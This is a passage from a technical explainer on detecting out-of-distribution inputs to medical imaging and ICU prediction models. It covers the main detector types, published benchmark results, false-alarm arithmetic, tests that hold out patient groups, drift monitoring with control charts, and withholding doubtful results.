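E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T)

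The developers choose the value of T. With T = 1, the first image has an energy of −5.02 and the second has an energy of −2.02. Higher energy indicates a less familiar image, so the energy score distinguishes these two images even though they have the same softmax scores.

Both scores fail when the model produces strong evidence for a wrong answer. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a model to name the instrument in images from gallbladder operations. When it labelled familiar images "grasper", a type of forceps, its average confidence was 79%. When it gave the same label to images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs, which involves other instruments, its average confidence was 94%. The features of the unknown instruments lay close to those of graspers, and the model had no label for "something else".

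### Distance from the training data

Detectors can also work on the features directly. **The Mahalanobis distance** measures how far an input's features lie from the average of the training data, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the input's list of features and μ is the average list. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a model with several possible answers, the detector typically computes a separate average for each answer and uses the smallest distance.

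Take a model with only two features, both averaging 0. The first has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the average on a ruler, but their scores differ:

- For (4, 0), D = √(4²/4) = 2.
- For (0, 4), D = √(4²/1) = 4.

A value of 4 is two standard deviations from the mean for the first feature, whose standard deviation is 2, but four for the second. A threshold of 3 would therefore pass the first point and flag the second. Some papers omit the square root and would report 4 and 16 instead of 2 and 4, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

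The formula assumes that the training features form a bell-shaped cloud around each average. It also needs enough training cases to estimate Σ. Woodland and colleagues had too few when they applied it to the raw features of a liver-outlining model trained on 337 MRI scans. Inverting the covariance matrix took 2.6 hours, and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes. The average distance was about 1,200 for the training scans but about 1.5 billion for scans from another hospital, whether the model had outlined the liver well or badly. A threshold based on the training scans would have been useless for those scans. The AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

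They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a long list of features with fewer combinations of them that capture most of the variation. With 256 combinations, the calculation took under three seconds and the AUROC rose to 0.93. The formula was the same, so its performance depended almost entirely on how the researchers prepared the features.

**The nearest-neighbour distance** makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It is the straight-line distance from the new input's features f(x) to those of the k-th closest training case, zₖ:

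s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(zₖ)‖

A nearest-neighbor score treats an input as familiar if at least k training cases lie close to it. With k = 1, a single odd training image could let similar odd images pass as familiar. On the same raw liver features on which the Mahalanobis distance failed, this score reached an AUROC of 0.87 with k = 256 and took a fraction of a second per scan.

This method requires the hospital to have a copy of the training images or their features. Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) note in *DIsoN* that privacy rules, trade secrets and the size of the data often prevent this. In their alternative, the hospital and the manufacturer jointly train a small network to tell the new scan from the training data, exchanging only the network's parameters. If the network learns the difference within a few rounds, the scan is probably unfamiliar. The drawback is that the training must be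 repeated for every scan.

### Density and reconstruction

**Density models** estimate how probable an input is under the distribution of the training data. Lotfi and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a network g that converts features into a standard bell curve by steps that can run in reverse. The probability density of x is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The first term is larger when g maps x closer to the centre of the bell curve. The second term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. The detector's score is −log p(x), so improbable inputs score high.

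*Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* points out that flows may assign unfamiliar inputs a higher probability than familiar ones. Part of the reason is geometric. A standard bell curve in 100 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all points drawn from it lie about 10 units away. An input exactly at the centre therefore gets the highest possible density, although hardly any training case is like it. Lotfi and colleagues ran their flow on the model's features instead of raw pixels, because pixel-based versions often respond to superficial patterns.

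**Reconstruction models** compress an input, rebuild it and measure what got lost. A simple version uses PCA. If z is the list of features, μ its average and W the matrix of main directions of variation in the training data, the score is the squared length of the part that those directions can't reproduce:

s(x) = ‖(z − μ) − WWᵀ(z − μ)‖²

The detector misses inputs that are extreme in a direction it keeps. In the two-feature example, if PCA keeps only the first, more variable feature, the point (0, 4) scores 16, but the point (40, 0) scores 0 even though it is 20 standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance would easily detect the second point, so several newer detectors combine the two approaches.

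### OpenMIBOOD's comparison of 24 detectors

Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 of these add-on detectors on 14 medical datasets, divided among three tasks:

- **Tumour cells:** The model distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes on microscope slides. Near-OOD slides show other kinds of tumour, some of them from dogs. Far-OOD images show cervical cells and breast cell samples with different stains.
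- **Surgery:** The model names the instrument in gallbladder operations. Near-OOD images come from similar or other abdominal operations with different instruments. Far-OOD images show bowel polyps and cataract surgery.
- **Brain MRI:** The model separates patients with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition. Near-OOD scans show strokes or tumours, or are CT instead of MRI. Far-OOD scans show the heart or abdomen.

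The table gives the AUROC for the main types of detector. ViM combines a reconstruction score with the energy score.

| Detector | Near-OOD, average | Far-OOD, tumour cells | Far-OOD, surgery | Far-OOD, brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| ViM | 0.807 | 0.848 | 0.553 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.786 | 0.909 | 0.515 | 1.000 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.716 | 0.902 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
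| Softmax | 0.532 | 0.809 | 0.325 | 0.785 |
| Energy | 0.488 | 0.845 | 0.343 | 0.697 |

Softmax and energy were close to guessing on near-OOD images. Detectors of this kind tend to do better than feature-based ones on everyday photographs, so a manufacturer who chose from the general literature could easily choose a poor detector. Far-OOD images were sometimes hard to detect too. In the surgery task, five of the six detectors in the table had an AUROC below 0.56 on bowel polyps and eye operations.

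The winning detector computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer and weights the layers using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Those examples came from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images, which gave the detector an advantage, and Gutbrod and colleagues mark its result as potentially misleading. A hospital rarely knows in advance what its unfamiliar inputs will look like. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that the best weights change a lot with the choice of examples. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the same detector's AUROC was only 0.544.

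The winning detector also seems to respond mainly to how the image was made. It distinguished slides almost perfectly when they came from another species, laboratory and scanner, but did much worse when only the cell type changed. A detector like this could flag suitable patients because the hospital bought a new scanner, and pass unsuitable ones examined on the old scanner.

A detector that works on a model's features cannot find a difference between patients that those features don't capture. For example, several detectors were poor at distinguishing moderately smoky surgical images from clear ones. The model was designed to identify instruments, and the smoke was often elsewhere in the image, so the model's features probably contained little information about smoke.

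Krumpl and colleagues tried to keep more of this information. Their detector, PRISM, combines features from early layers, which respond to edges and colours, with features from later layers, which respond more to content. It multiplies a squared Mahalanobis distance by a reconstruction score and uses no unfamiliar examples for tuning. On the OpenMIBOOD datasets it averaged 0.949, compared with 0.835 for the one-layer Mahalanobis distance, and it added less than 1% to the computing time when processing images in batches. That is a large improvement, but the averages mix near-OOD images with others that are much easier to detect.

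Near-OOD detection is also unsolved outside medicine. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 photographs from a well-known test set that turned out to belong to none of its categories. Every combination of model and detector tested had a false positive rate of at least 51% at a true positive rate of 95%.

### Perfect scores on easy tests

A single average can hide how much of the test was easy, as in Lotfi and colleagues' benchmark, MedOOD. Their model graded brain tumours on MRI scans of adults. They tested it on 155 familiar scans, 80 of them from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and on about 2,000 unfamiliar ones. The normalizing flow had an AUROC of 0.846, compared with 0.809 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.807 for ViM and 0.466 for softmax.

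| What differed from the training scans | AUROC of the flow |
|---|---|
| Organ (abdomen or lower spine) | 1.000 |
| Type of scan (CT, or MRI with other settings or contrast) | 0.944 |
| Image quality (ten simulated faults) | 0.910 |
| Patient group | 0.703 |
| Diagnosis (such as stroke, or no disease) | 0.684 |

The flow scored perfectly on the other organs and on five of the simulated faults, including motion and noise. Without those tests, which account for 605 of the unfamiliar scans, its average would fall from 0.846 to about 0.78. The lowest scores are in the rows that matter most for out-of-scope use, which cover scans of the right organ but the wrong kind of patient or disease.

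With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar scans in MedOOD, the flow would also flag 67.7% of the familiar ones. A hospital could reduce these false alarms only by missing many more unfamiliar scans.

Lotfi and colleagues also used MedMNIST, a collection of medical images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. The familiar images were CT slices of the abdomen seen from above or below. The flow had an AUROC of 1.000 on tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal photographs and blood cells, but only 0.782 on slices of the same kind of CT scan seen from the front. The ranking of the older detectors also reversed between the two benchmarks, with softmax beating the Mahalanobis distance on MedMNIST by 0.855 to 0.647 but losing to it badly on MedOOD. A good result on one set of medical images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

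*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical AI company VUNO, compares two detectors on an easier task, separating ordinary colour photographs of the retina from other images. The company used datasets totalling 61,143 images. One detector was a deep neural network, and the other used 39 simple measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. Both reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000. At the lowest resolution, the simpler detector took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and the neural network took 183.

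Most of the other images were brain scans, chest X-rays, skin photographs and the like, and the detectors had trained on examples of them. The test did not measure whether the detectors can flag a retina photograph of an unsuitable patient. But it showed that a lightweight detector can recognize images of the wrong kind, a check missing from 16Bit's bone-age application, which gave bone ages for flowers and cars.

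### Failed outlines of livers and lung tumours

A clinician may care more about whether the result is wrong than whether the scan is unusual. Woodland and colleagues tested for wrong results directly by counting a scan as OOD if the model outlined the liver badly. The cut-off was a Dice score of 0.95 for most models, but they lowered it to 0.80 for one model because only one of its outlines reached 0.95.

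| Test scans | Poor outlines | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 MRI scans | 14 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 352 MRI scans, Dice cut-off 0.80 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 248 CT scans | 22 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

No detector was reliable across all three tests. The high scores in the first row come from only 27 scans. The researchers also tried many settings for each detector and reported the one with the highest AUROC on the test scans, which makes the figures optimistic. In the second row, the nearest-neighbour detector's average precision (the share of its alarms that are correct, averaged over the possible thresholds) was only 0.33. When failures are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even with an AUROC of 0.87.

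An unfamiliar scan does not always produce a bad result. In the smallest test, the distance-based detectors gave especially high scores to six images from one patient with a large tumour and missing parts of the liver, but the quality of the outlines varied widely.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, dropped the requirement that a detector should cope with anything. They reasoned that hospitals can predict many common mistakes, such as sending an abdominal scan to a lung program. Their detector, RF-Deep, works in four steps:

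1. The lung-tumour model marks what it takes to be a tumour.
2. RF-Deep cuts out several blocks of the scan around each marked region.
3. It extracts the model's features for those blocks.
4. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, estimates the probability that the scan is OOD.

The random forest trains on both familiar and unfamiliar scans, and 20 of each can be enough. The evaluation covered 2,232 CT scans. On near-OOD chest scans, RF-Deep had an AUROC of 0.958 for patients with a blood clot in the lung and 0.933 for patients who had tested negative for COVID-19. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.873 and 0.845 on the same features, so the training examples clearly helped.

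RF-Deep's score of 1.000 on scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens is another far-OOD result, which Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan call a "sanity check". More convincingly, the detector scored 0.947 on patients with COVID-19 and 0.973 on patients with breast cancer, although neither group was in its training data.

The detector was much weaker when the model marked only a small region as tumour. Among such scans, the version meant for unknown types of input missed 69% of the patients with blood clots and 54% of those without COVID-19. A version trained for the specific type missed 6% and 17%, respectively. Small false tumours are also easy for a radiologist to mistake for real ones.

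The lung model marked nothing in about a third of the abdominal scans. Treating an empty result as an alarm improved detection on the near-OOD scans and added fewer than three false alarms among about 98 familiar ones. This worked because every familiar patient in the study had a tumour. In a screening programme, where most people have none, the same rule would flag nearly everyone.

### Asking doctors about the doubtful cases

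In *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the detector learns from doctors while it is in use. Cases arrive one at a time, and the detector can refer at most 5% of them to a doctor. It selects cases whose scores fall just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary, because wrongly accepting an unfamiliar case is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting a familiar one. The doctor gives a diagnosis or judges whether the case is within the model's intended use.

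CHILD stores the features of each reviewed case. When a new case arrives, it finds the most similar case that doctors confirmed as familiar and the most similar one they confirmed as unfamiliar. It then shifts the detector's score toward the closer of the two, and by more if the match is very close, without changing the diagnostic model.

The researchers tested CHILD on two sets of skin images and two sets of tissue slides. Adding it to an existing detector raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819 and cut FPR95 from 72.6% to 60.3%. Most of the AUROC gain came from one set of skin images (0.714 to 0.821) and one set of tissue slides (0.837 to 0.940). On the other skin set, AUROC rose only from 0.749 to 0.762.

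Choosing which cases to review mattered less than remembering the answers. When the researchers picked cases at random but kept the rest of the method, the average AUROC was still 0.814. However, no doctors took part, and the researchers took the answers from the datasets' labels, so every answer was immediate and correct. Real doctors would sometimes be slow or wrong, and CHILD would apply their mistakes to later patients who look similar.

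### False alarms among 1,000 patients

A hospital cannot work out from these scores alone how many alarms to expect or how many will be correct, because both numbers also depend on how many patients are out of scope. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are out of scope, and that the detector flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity).

- It flags 16 of the 20 out-of-scope patients and misses 4.
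- It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 patients.
- The total is 65 alarms, of which 16, or about one in four, are right.

The same detector looks very different in hospitals with more or fewer out-of-scope patients.

| Out of scope per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

In hospitals that also use an input gate, a smaller share of the detector's alarms will therefore be correct. If an age rule stops 15 of the 20 out-of-scope patients first, the detector will correctly flag 4 of the remaining 5 and still raise about 50 false alarms. Patients are safer, but only about 7% of the alarms are correct, and clinicians who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them.

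A sensitivity of 80% is also optimistic. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.96 to combine 80% sensitivity with 95% specificity. The flow's AUROC on MedOOD was 0.846. Under the same assumption, at 95% specificity, it would catch about 42% of unfamiliar patients, or 8 of the 20, and still raise 49 false alarms. If it were set to catch 95%, it would find 19 of the 20 but, at the false-alarm rate measured on MedOOD, wrongly flag about 660 of the other 980.

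Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be right, but the detector misses more out-of-scope patients. Under the same bell-curve assumption, moving the better detector from 95% to 99% specificity would cut the false alarms from 49 to about 10. Slightly more than half of its alarms would then be right. But it would catch only about 11 of the 20 out-of-scope patients instead of 16, and the other 9 would get a result with no alarm.

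## Whether detection works for untested patient groups

When researchers left real groups of patients out of the training data, most detectors did little better than chance at flagging groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity. Hospitals would most like a detector to catch patients from groups on which nobody tested the model, such as young children or people with darker skin. A detector that caught 80% of out-of-scope patients would be worth having despite its false alarms.

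### Why an untested patient can look familiar

Sometimes the input does not show how new patients differ from those the model was tested on. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines existed and would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients were vaccinated. A chest X-ray does not show whether a patient has been vaccinated, so a detector that receives only the X-ray cannot detect this change.

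In other cases the input shows the difference but the model discards it, as probably happened with the smoke in the surgical images. Training a network to tell trucks from cars makes it keep whatever separates those two but doesn't require it to keep anything else, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a Mahalanobis detector could use its features to pick out dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training hadn't required the network to separate cats from dogs. A model trained to detect pneumonia may likewise discard signs of a patient's age.

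Li and colleagues also estimated how well any detector of this type could do. They trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector has no unfamiliar images to train on, and tested it on further images. On the hardest datasets, even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two, so a better distance formula would not have helped.

Patient groups also overlap. A 65-year-old in intensive care may have the same heart rate, blood pressure and sodium level as a 75-year-old. Suppose a detector uses 100 independent, normally distributed measurements, and the average of each one differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups.

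- One measurement alone gives an AUROC of 0.56.
- A classifier that has learned from both groups can add up the 100 small differences and reach 0.92.
- The Mahalanobis distance reaches only 0.58. Its square averages 100 for familiar patients, with a standard deviation of about 14, and 104 for the other group.

The distance does so badly because it counts deviations in every direction equally, so random variation hides the small consistent difference. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in real networks. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and combinations that helped with one set of these images made detection worse on others.

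### Unfamiliar patients and wrong results

As the liver scans showed, unfamiliar inputs do not always lead to bad results. Patients who look ordinary can also get wrong results.

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both from 44,837 patients at three Dutch hospitals. Its models estimate the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. OLVG and Amsterdam UMC perform heart surgery, but Maasstad does not.

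The OLVG model's average risk estimate for heart surgery patients at Amsterdam UMC was almost four times too high, even though its training data included thousands of heart surgery patients. It predicted an average risk of 8.5%, but only 2.2% died or returned. The estimate was too high partly because OLVG's own heart surgery patients died or returned about twice as often as Amsterdam's, so similar records implied different risks at the two hospitals.

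The Maasstad model's training data included no heart surgery patients. It still predicted an average risk of 5.2% for those at OLVG, not far from the actual 4.3%, but it ranked them by risk less well than the local model did (AUROC 0.641 versus 0.716). So whether its results count as wrong depends on what the hospital uses them for.

In a simpler example, the adult model outlined teenagers' lungs almost as well as adults', so a detector that blocked every child's scan would have discarded those outlines.

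### The argument against detectors, and the reply

Li and colleagues conclude that most detectors rely on signals that don't show whether an input comes from a different population, such as features far from the training data or low confidence. Low confidence means only that the model does not clearly favor one of the labels it was trained on, so a detector that relies on it can flag a typical patient with borderline disease and miss a patient from another population. They found that this problem remained with the usual remedies, including larger models, more data, ensembles and training on examples of unfamiliar images. They add that density models have their own limits.

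*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) argues that hospital software should flag patients unlike those in a model's training data before it makes a prediction, because nobody can guarantee how the model will perform on them. On this view, a flag means that evidence is missing, and it can be useful even if the prediction turns out to be right.

Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliar patients get worse predictions. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) reports this for models that compare the quality of intensive care units and models that predict which patients will fall. In the Dutch study, all the models did worse on the 1% of patients with the highest out-of-distribution (OOD) scores. Among the remaining 99%, however, the models from other hospitals performed about equally well whatever the score.

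A very high score is therefore a good reason for caution. The defence is weaker for untested groups, because their members rarely score that high. A classifier could learn to separate two populations if it had examples of both, and Li and colleagues don't deny this. But a developer with enough children's X-rays to train a detector for children could use them to measure how well the model works on children, which is what the clinician wants to know.

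### Tests that hold out real groups

To test a detector on a patient group, researchers train it on everyone else and check whether it gives the excluded patients higher scores. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, did this with records from two US intensive care databases. They held out newborns, ethnic groups, one sex, emergency or planned admissions, and patients with diagnoses such as epilepsy or kidney failure. They checked whether models that predict death were less certain about the excluded patients. Only newborns stood out, and they also differed from the other patients on the largest share of measurements. Two simple density models also failed on the other groups, though less badly.

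Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, turned the method into a guide for hospitals. To test a detector, a hospital can use patients whom the model's developers excluded from their study, or deliberately remove a group from the training data. They recommend density models over the classifier's own confidence. They also warn that a detector may flag patients from a group that made up only a small part of the training data.

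The guide lists age and race as groups to test, but the researchers' own experiments in Amsterdam covered groups defined by treatment, discharge and disease. Their best detector, a normalizing flow, reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, and more than 0.90 for patients with COVID-19. Both groups are severely ill in ways that alter many measurements, so these scores are little evidence of how well the detector would flag patients of an untested age or race. The COVID-19 records also came from a separate database, and the detector scored above 0.90 on patients who were only suspected of having the disease. Some of its success may therefore reflect how hospitals collected the data.

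Azizmalayeri and colleagues did test age and ethnicity. They compared 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU, a database covering many US hospitals, and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, which covers a single hospital. Seventeen detectors rely on a prediction model, and the researchers tried each of those with three kinds of network. The table shows the best result for each group. The last column estimates the share of unfamiliar patients a detector would catch if it flagged 5% of familiar ones, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

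| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best AUROC | Estimated share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, eICU | 70 or younger | 0.52 | 6% |
| Over 70, MIMIC-IV | 70 or younger | 0.57 | 8% |
| White, eICU | Other ethnicities | 0.61 | 11% |
| First treated in cardiovascular intensive care, MIMIC-IV | First treated in other units | 0.80 | 32% |
| All of eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | Nearly all |
| All of MIMIC-IV | eICU | 1.00 | Nearly all |

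Flagging patients at random would catch 5%. The figures for age are hardly better, and some of the difference may be luck, because they are the best of 58 combinations of detector and network. A hospital also could not choose the detector that did best on one characteristic and rely on it for others. The flow was best for ethnicity, but it scored 0.32 for care unit, which is worse than guessing.

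The researchers suggest overlap as a reason for the poor results, but it is probably not the only one. When they multiplied a single measurement by ten, which makes a record clearly abnormal, the best detector reached only 0.84 on eICU and 0.78 on MIMIC-IV.

An input gate would separate the two age groups perfectly if the record includes a birth date. The value of statistical detection depends on whether it catches differences that nobody records, which is harder to test because researchers need a label to hold a group out.

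**Children's X-rays.** Results look better for children's images sent to an adult model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, trained a network to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays in a large US collection of mainly adult images. Their detector compares a new X-ray's features with the average of the training images and flags the X-ray if the similarity is more than three standard deviations from the usual value. It flagged 85.4% of children's X-rays and passed 85.1% of adults'. An earlier type of detector flagged 68.5% and passed 83.4%.

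At a hospital where 4 of every 100 chest X-rays are of children, this detector would flag about 3 of the 4, along with 14 of the 96 adults. It may also be responding to something other than age. The children's images came from a separate collection, and the detector also flagged 85.2% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. A fair test would use X-rays of adults and children taken at the same hospital on the same machines.

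**Skin tone.** *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) used a skin disease classifier trained on close-up images, few of which showed dark skin. It tested whether detectors could flag ordinary camera and phone photographs, or diseases left out of training, as unfamiliar. The paper's own method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on the photographs, compared with 0.744 for softmax. The detectors worked better on unfamiliar images of darker skin than of lighter skin, and the researchers think the unbalanced training data is the likely cause.

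If darker skin itself raises the score, such a detector would also flag more of the ordinary images of patients with dark skin. That might protect them from unreliable results, but it would leave them with fewer results than other patients.

### What many patients show together

Some changes in a patient population can be detected only by looking at many patients together. For example, an eye clinic may use software almost entirely on one ethnic group when the manufacturer tested it on a mixed population. Each photograph resembles some of those in the test data, so a detector that checks one image at a time will find nothing unusual, even though the mix of patients has changed.

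The patient mix matters when a model works better for some groups than for others. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, trained a model on retinal photographs from California to find diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral. It caught 79% of cases in Indian patients, 66% in Latin American patients, 54% in white patients and 50% in Native American patients. White patients supplied 11% of the training images, so their photographs were not out of distribution, but the model still missed almost half of their cases. Koch and colleagues note that their model was for demonstration and would need a better cut-off before use.

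To look for such changes, they used two-sample tests, which estimate whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The most successful one worked like this:

1. Take a set of reference images, from the data used to validate the model, and a set of new images from the clinic.
2. Train a classifier on part of each set to tell reference images from new ones. It needs no diagnoses.
3. Run the classifier on the remaining images.
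4. If it separates them better than chance would allow, conclude that the population has changed.

Suppose the last two steps use 500 reference images and 500 new ones. A classifier that guesses will get about 500 of the 1,000 right, with a standard deviation of 16. Guessing would get 540 or more right less than 1% of the time, so a score of 540 is strong evidence that a classifier is not just guessing. But 54% accuracy is nearly useless for deciding whether any one image is unusual.

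Koch and colleagues simulated several changes using 130,486 images. The hospital needs as many new images as the table lists, and the manufacturer needs the same number of reference images.

| All the new images show | Images for training | Images for testing | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality too poor to interpret, absent from the reference set | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| White patients | 100 | 500 | 100% |
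| Patients with other eye diseases | 500 | 100 | 100% |
| The lowest acceptable quality | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Asian patients, or patients of African descent | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Latin American patients, the majority in the reference set | 2,000 | 500 | Nearly 100% |
| Women | 30,000 | 500 | 79% |

A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would need ten days to collect 1,000 and ten months to collect the 30,500 in the last row. The simulations also replaced the whole patient mix at once. When Koch and colleagues made a smaller change by over-representing low-quality images to varying degrees, the tests detected it less often. A clinic where the share of an untested group rises from 5% to 10% would need more images than the table lists.

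A **control chart** is better suited to slow or partial changes because it follows the data from day to day. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the usual form, in which staff plot a summary number over time and investigate when it leaves its normal range. A narrower range catches changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

Zamzmi and colleagues compared two kinds of chart. The simpler one raises an alarm when the average score for the day is more than three standard deviations from normal. The other, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations over many days. For a rise in the score, the running total is

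Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

where xᵢ is the average score on day i, μ₀ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often half a standard deviation. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit, often four standard deviations. A mirror-image total tracks falls in the score.

Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, and children's images score on average three standard deviations above adults'. If the number of children rises from 0 to 4 a day, the daily average rises by 0.12 standard deviations. The average of 100 images normally varies by 0.1 from day to day, so the rise is 1.2 times the normal variation. The simple chart would catch this on about one day in 28. The CUSUM total would grow by about 0.7 a day and pass 4 on the sixth day.

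In the researchers' simulation, children made up 0 to 1% of the 100 daily X-rays for the first month and 3 to 5% after that. The CUSUM control chart detected the change within a day, but it had raised false alarms during the first month, perhaps because the older children's X-rays looked much like adults'. With the usual settings and normally distributed data, false alarms should occur about once every 168 days, so the real scores may not have met the chart's assumptions.

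The chart also does not identify the cause of an alarm. Zamzmi and colleagues knew they had added children, but they write that age, the hospital or the imaging equipment could have produced the same signal. A hospital would have to find the cause with the manufacturer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. If it ran a test every week at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, it would investigate two or three false alarms a year.

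An alarm may correctly detect a change that is harmless. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed this by changing the features inside two chest X-ray models only in directions that do not affect the last layer's output. All 18 outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A test on the features still raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none. The two models were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the result also held for two better ones.

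The researchers then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise. The test on the features detected 97% of these changes and the test on the outputs detected 52%. The average change in the model's probabilities was the best guide to how much less accurate those probabilities became. Changes in the features were a better guide to how much worse the model became at ranking patients. A hospital that monitors only the features or only the probabilities could miss the decline in performance that matters to it.

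Monitoring in practice may mostly find technical faults. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial where a detector flagged 78 of 898 chest X-rays at one site. About 90% of the flagged images had quality problems, most often a badly positioned patient. Such alarms are useful to the X-ray department, but they don't show that the detector would flag patients from an untested group.

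### Testing on a hospital's own patients

A hospital can check more directly whether a model works for its patients by running it on past patients whose outcomes are known and comparing the results by age, sex, ethnicity and type of illness. At Amsterdam UMC, such a test would have shown the OLVG model predicting about 122 deaths or returns to intensive care among 1,436 heart surgery patients, when about 32 happened.

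That test takes little work because the hospital's records already include the outcomes. Testing imaging software usually takes more, since specialists may have to review each scan to establish the correct answer. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* notes that tracking accuracy after installation also requires new expert labels at regular intervals.

The number of scans needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 140 patients who have the disease. If one patient in ten has it, that means 1,400 scans. Children make up about 4% of imaging examinations, so getting the same precision for them would require about 35,000 scans from patients of all ages. At 100 scans a day, that would take almost a year, and measuring sensitivity separately for infants and teenagers with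 the same precision would take longer.

Estimates for small groups are therefore uncertain even in large studies. The 50% sensitivity for Native American patients in Koch and colleagues' study comes from 261 images. Judging by the other published rates, only about 45 of these showed disease that needed referral, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. Good results can be just as uncertain. If a model misses none of the 20 sick infants in a hospital's test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

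*TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that overall figures can also hide a decline in a small group. If 4% of patients are children and the model's sensitivity in them falls from 90% to 50%, overall sensitivity drops by less than two percentage points, assuming the disease is equally common at all ages.

If the test results are poor, the hospital can adjust the model's probabilities or retrain it on local data. Dam and colleagues describe retraining as slow and costly, and they calculated that their model needed 7,300 to 8,800 patients. Maasstad recorded 10,092 suitable patients in almost 15 years, so a hospital of its size would need more than a decade to collect enough data. Even then, the data might include too few patients from the group that prompted the retraining.

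Hospitals can pool their data to get larger groups. When Dam and colleagues trained a model on data from OLVG and Maasstad together, it did slightly better at Amsterdam UMC than either hospital's own model, with an AUROC of 0.711 compared with 0.705 and 0.697. But the pooled model still predicted a risk of 6.8% for Amsterdam UMC's heart surgery patients, three times the actual rate.

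## Withholding the result and handing the case to a clinician

A hospital with too few patients to test or retrain a model for a small group can still stop the software from giving doubtful results. Once a gate, a detector or the model's own low confidence marks a case as doubtful, the software can respond in three ways:

- **Show the result with a warning.** The clinician sees both and decides how much to rely on the result.
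- **Hide the result.** The model runs, but the clinician sees only a message that there is no result. The hospital can store the hidden result and compare it with the diagnosis later.
- **Block the model.** The model never runs, so nobody can check afterwards whether its result would have been right.

Hiding and blocking are both forms of abstention and look the same to the clinician. Software with several outputs can also abstain on one finding and show the rest.

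### Coverage and selective risk

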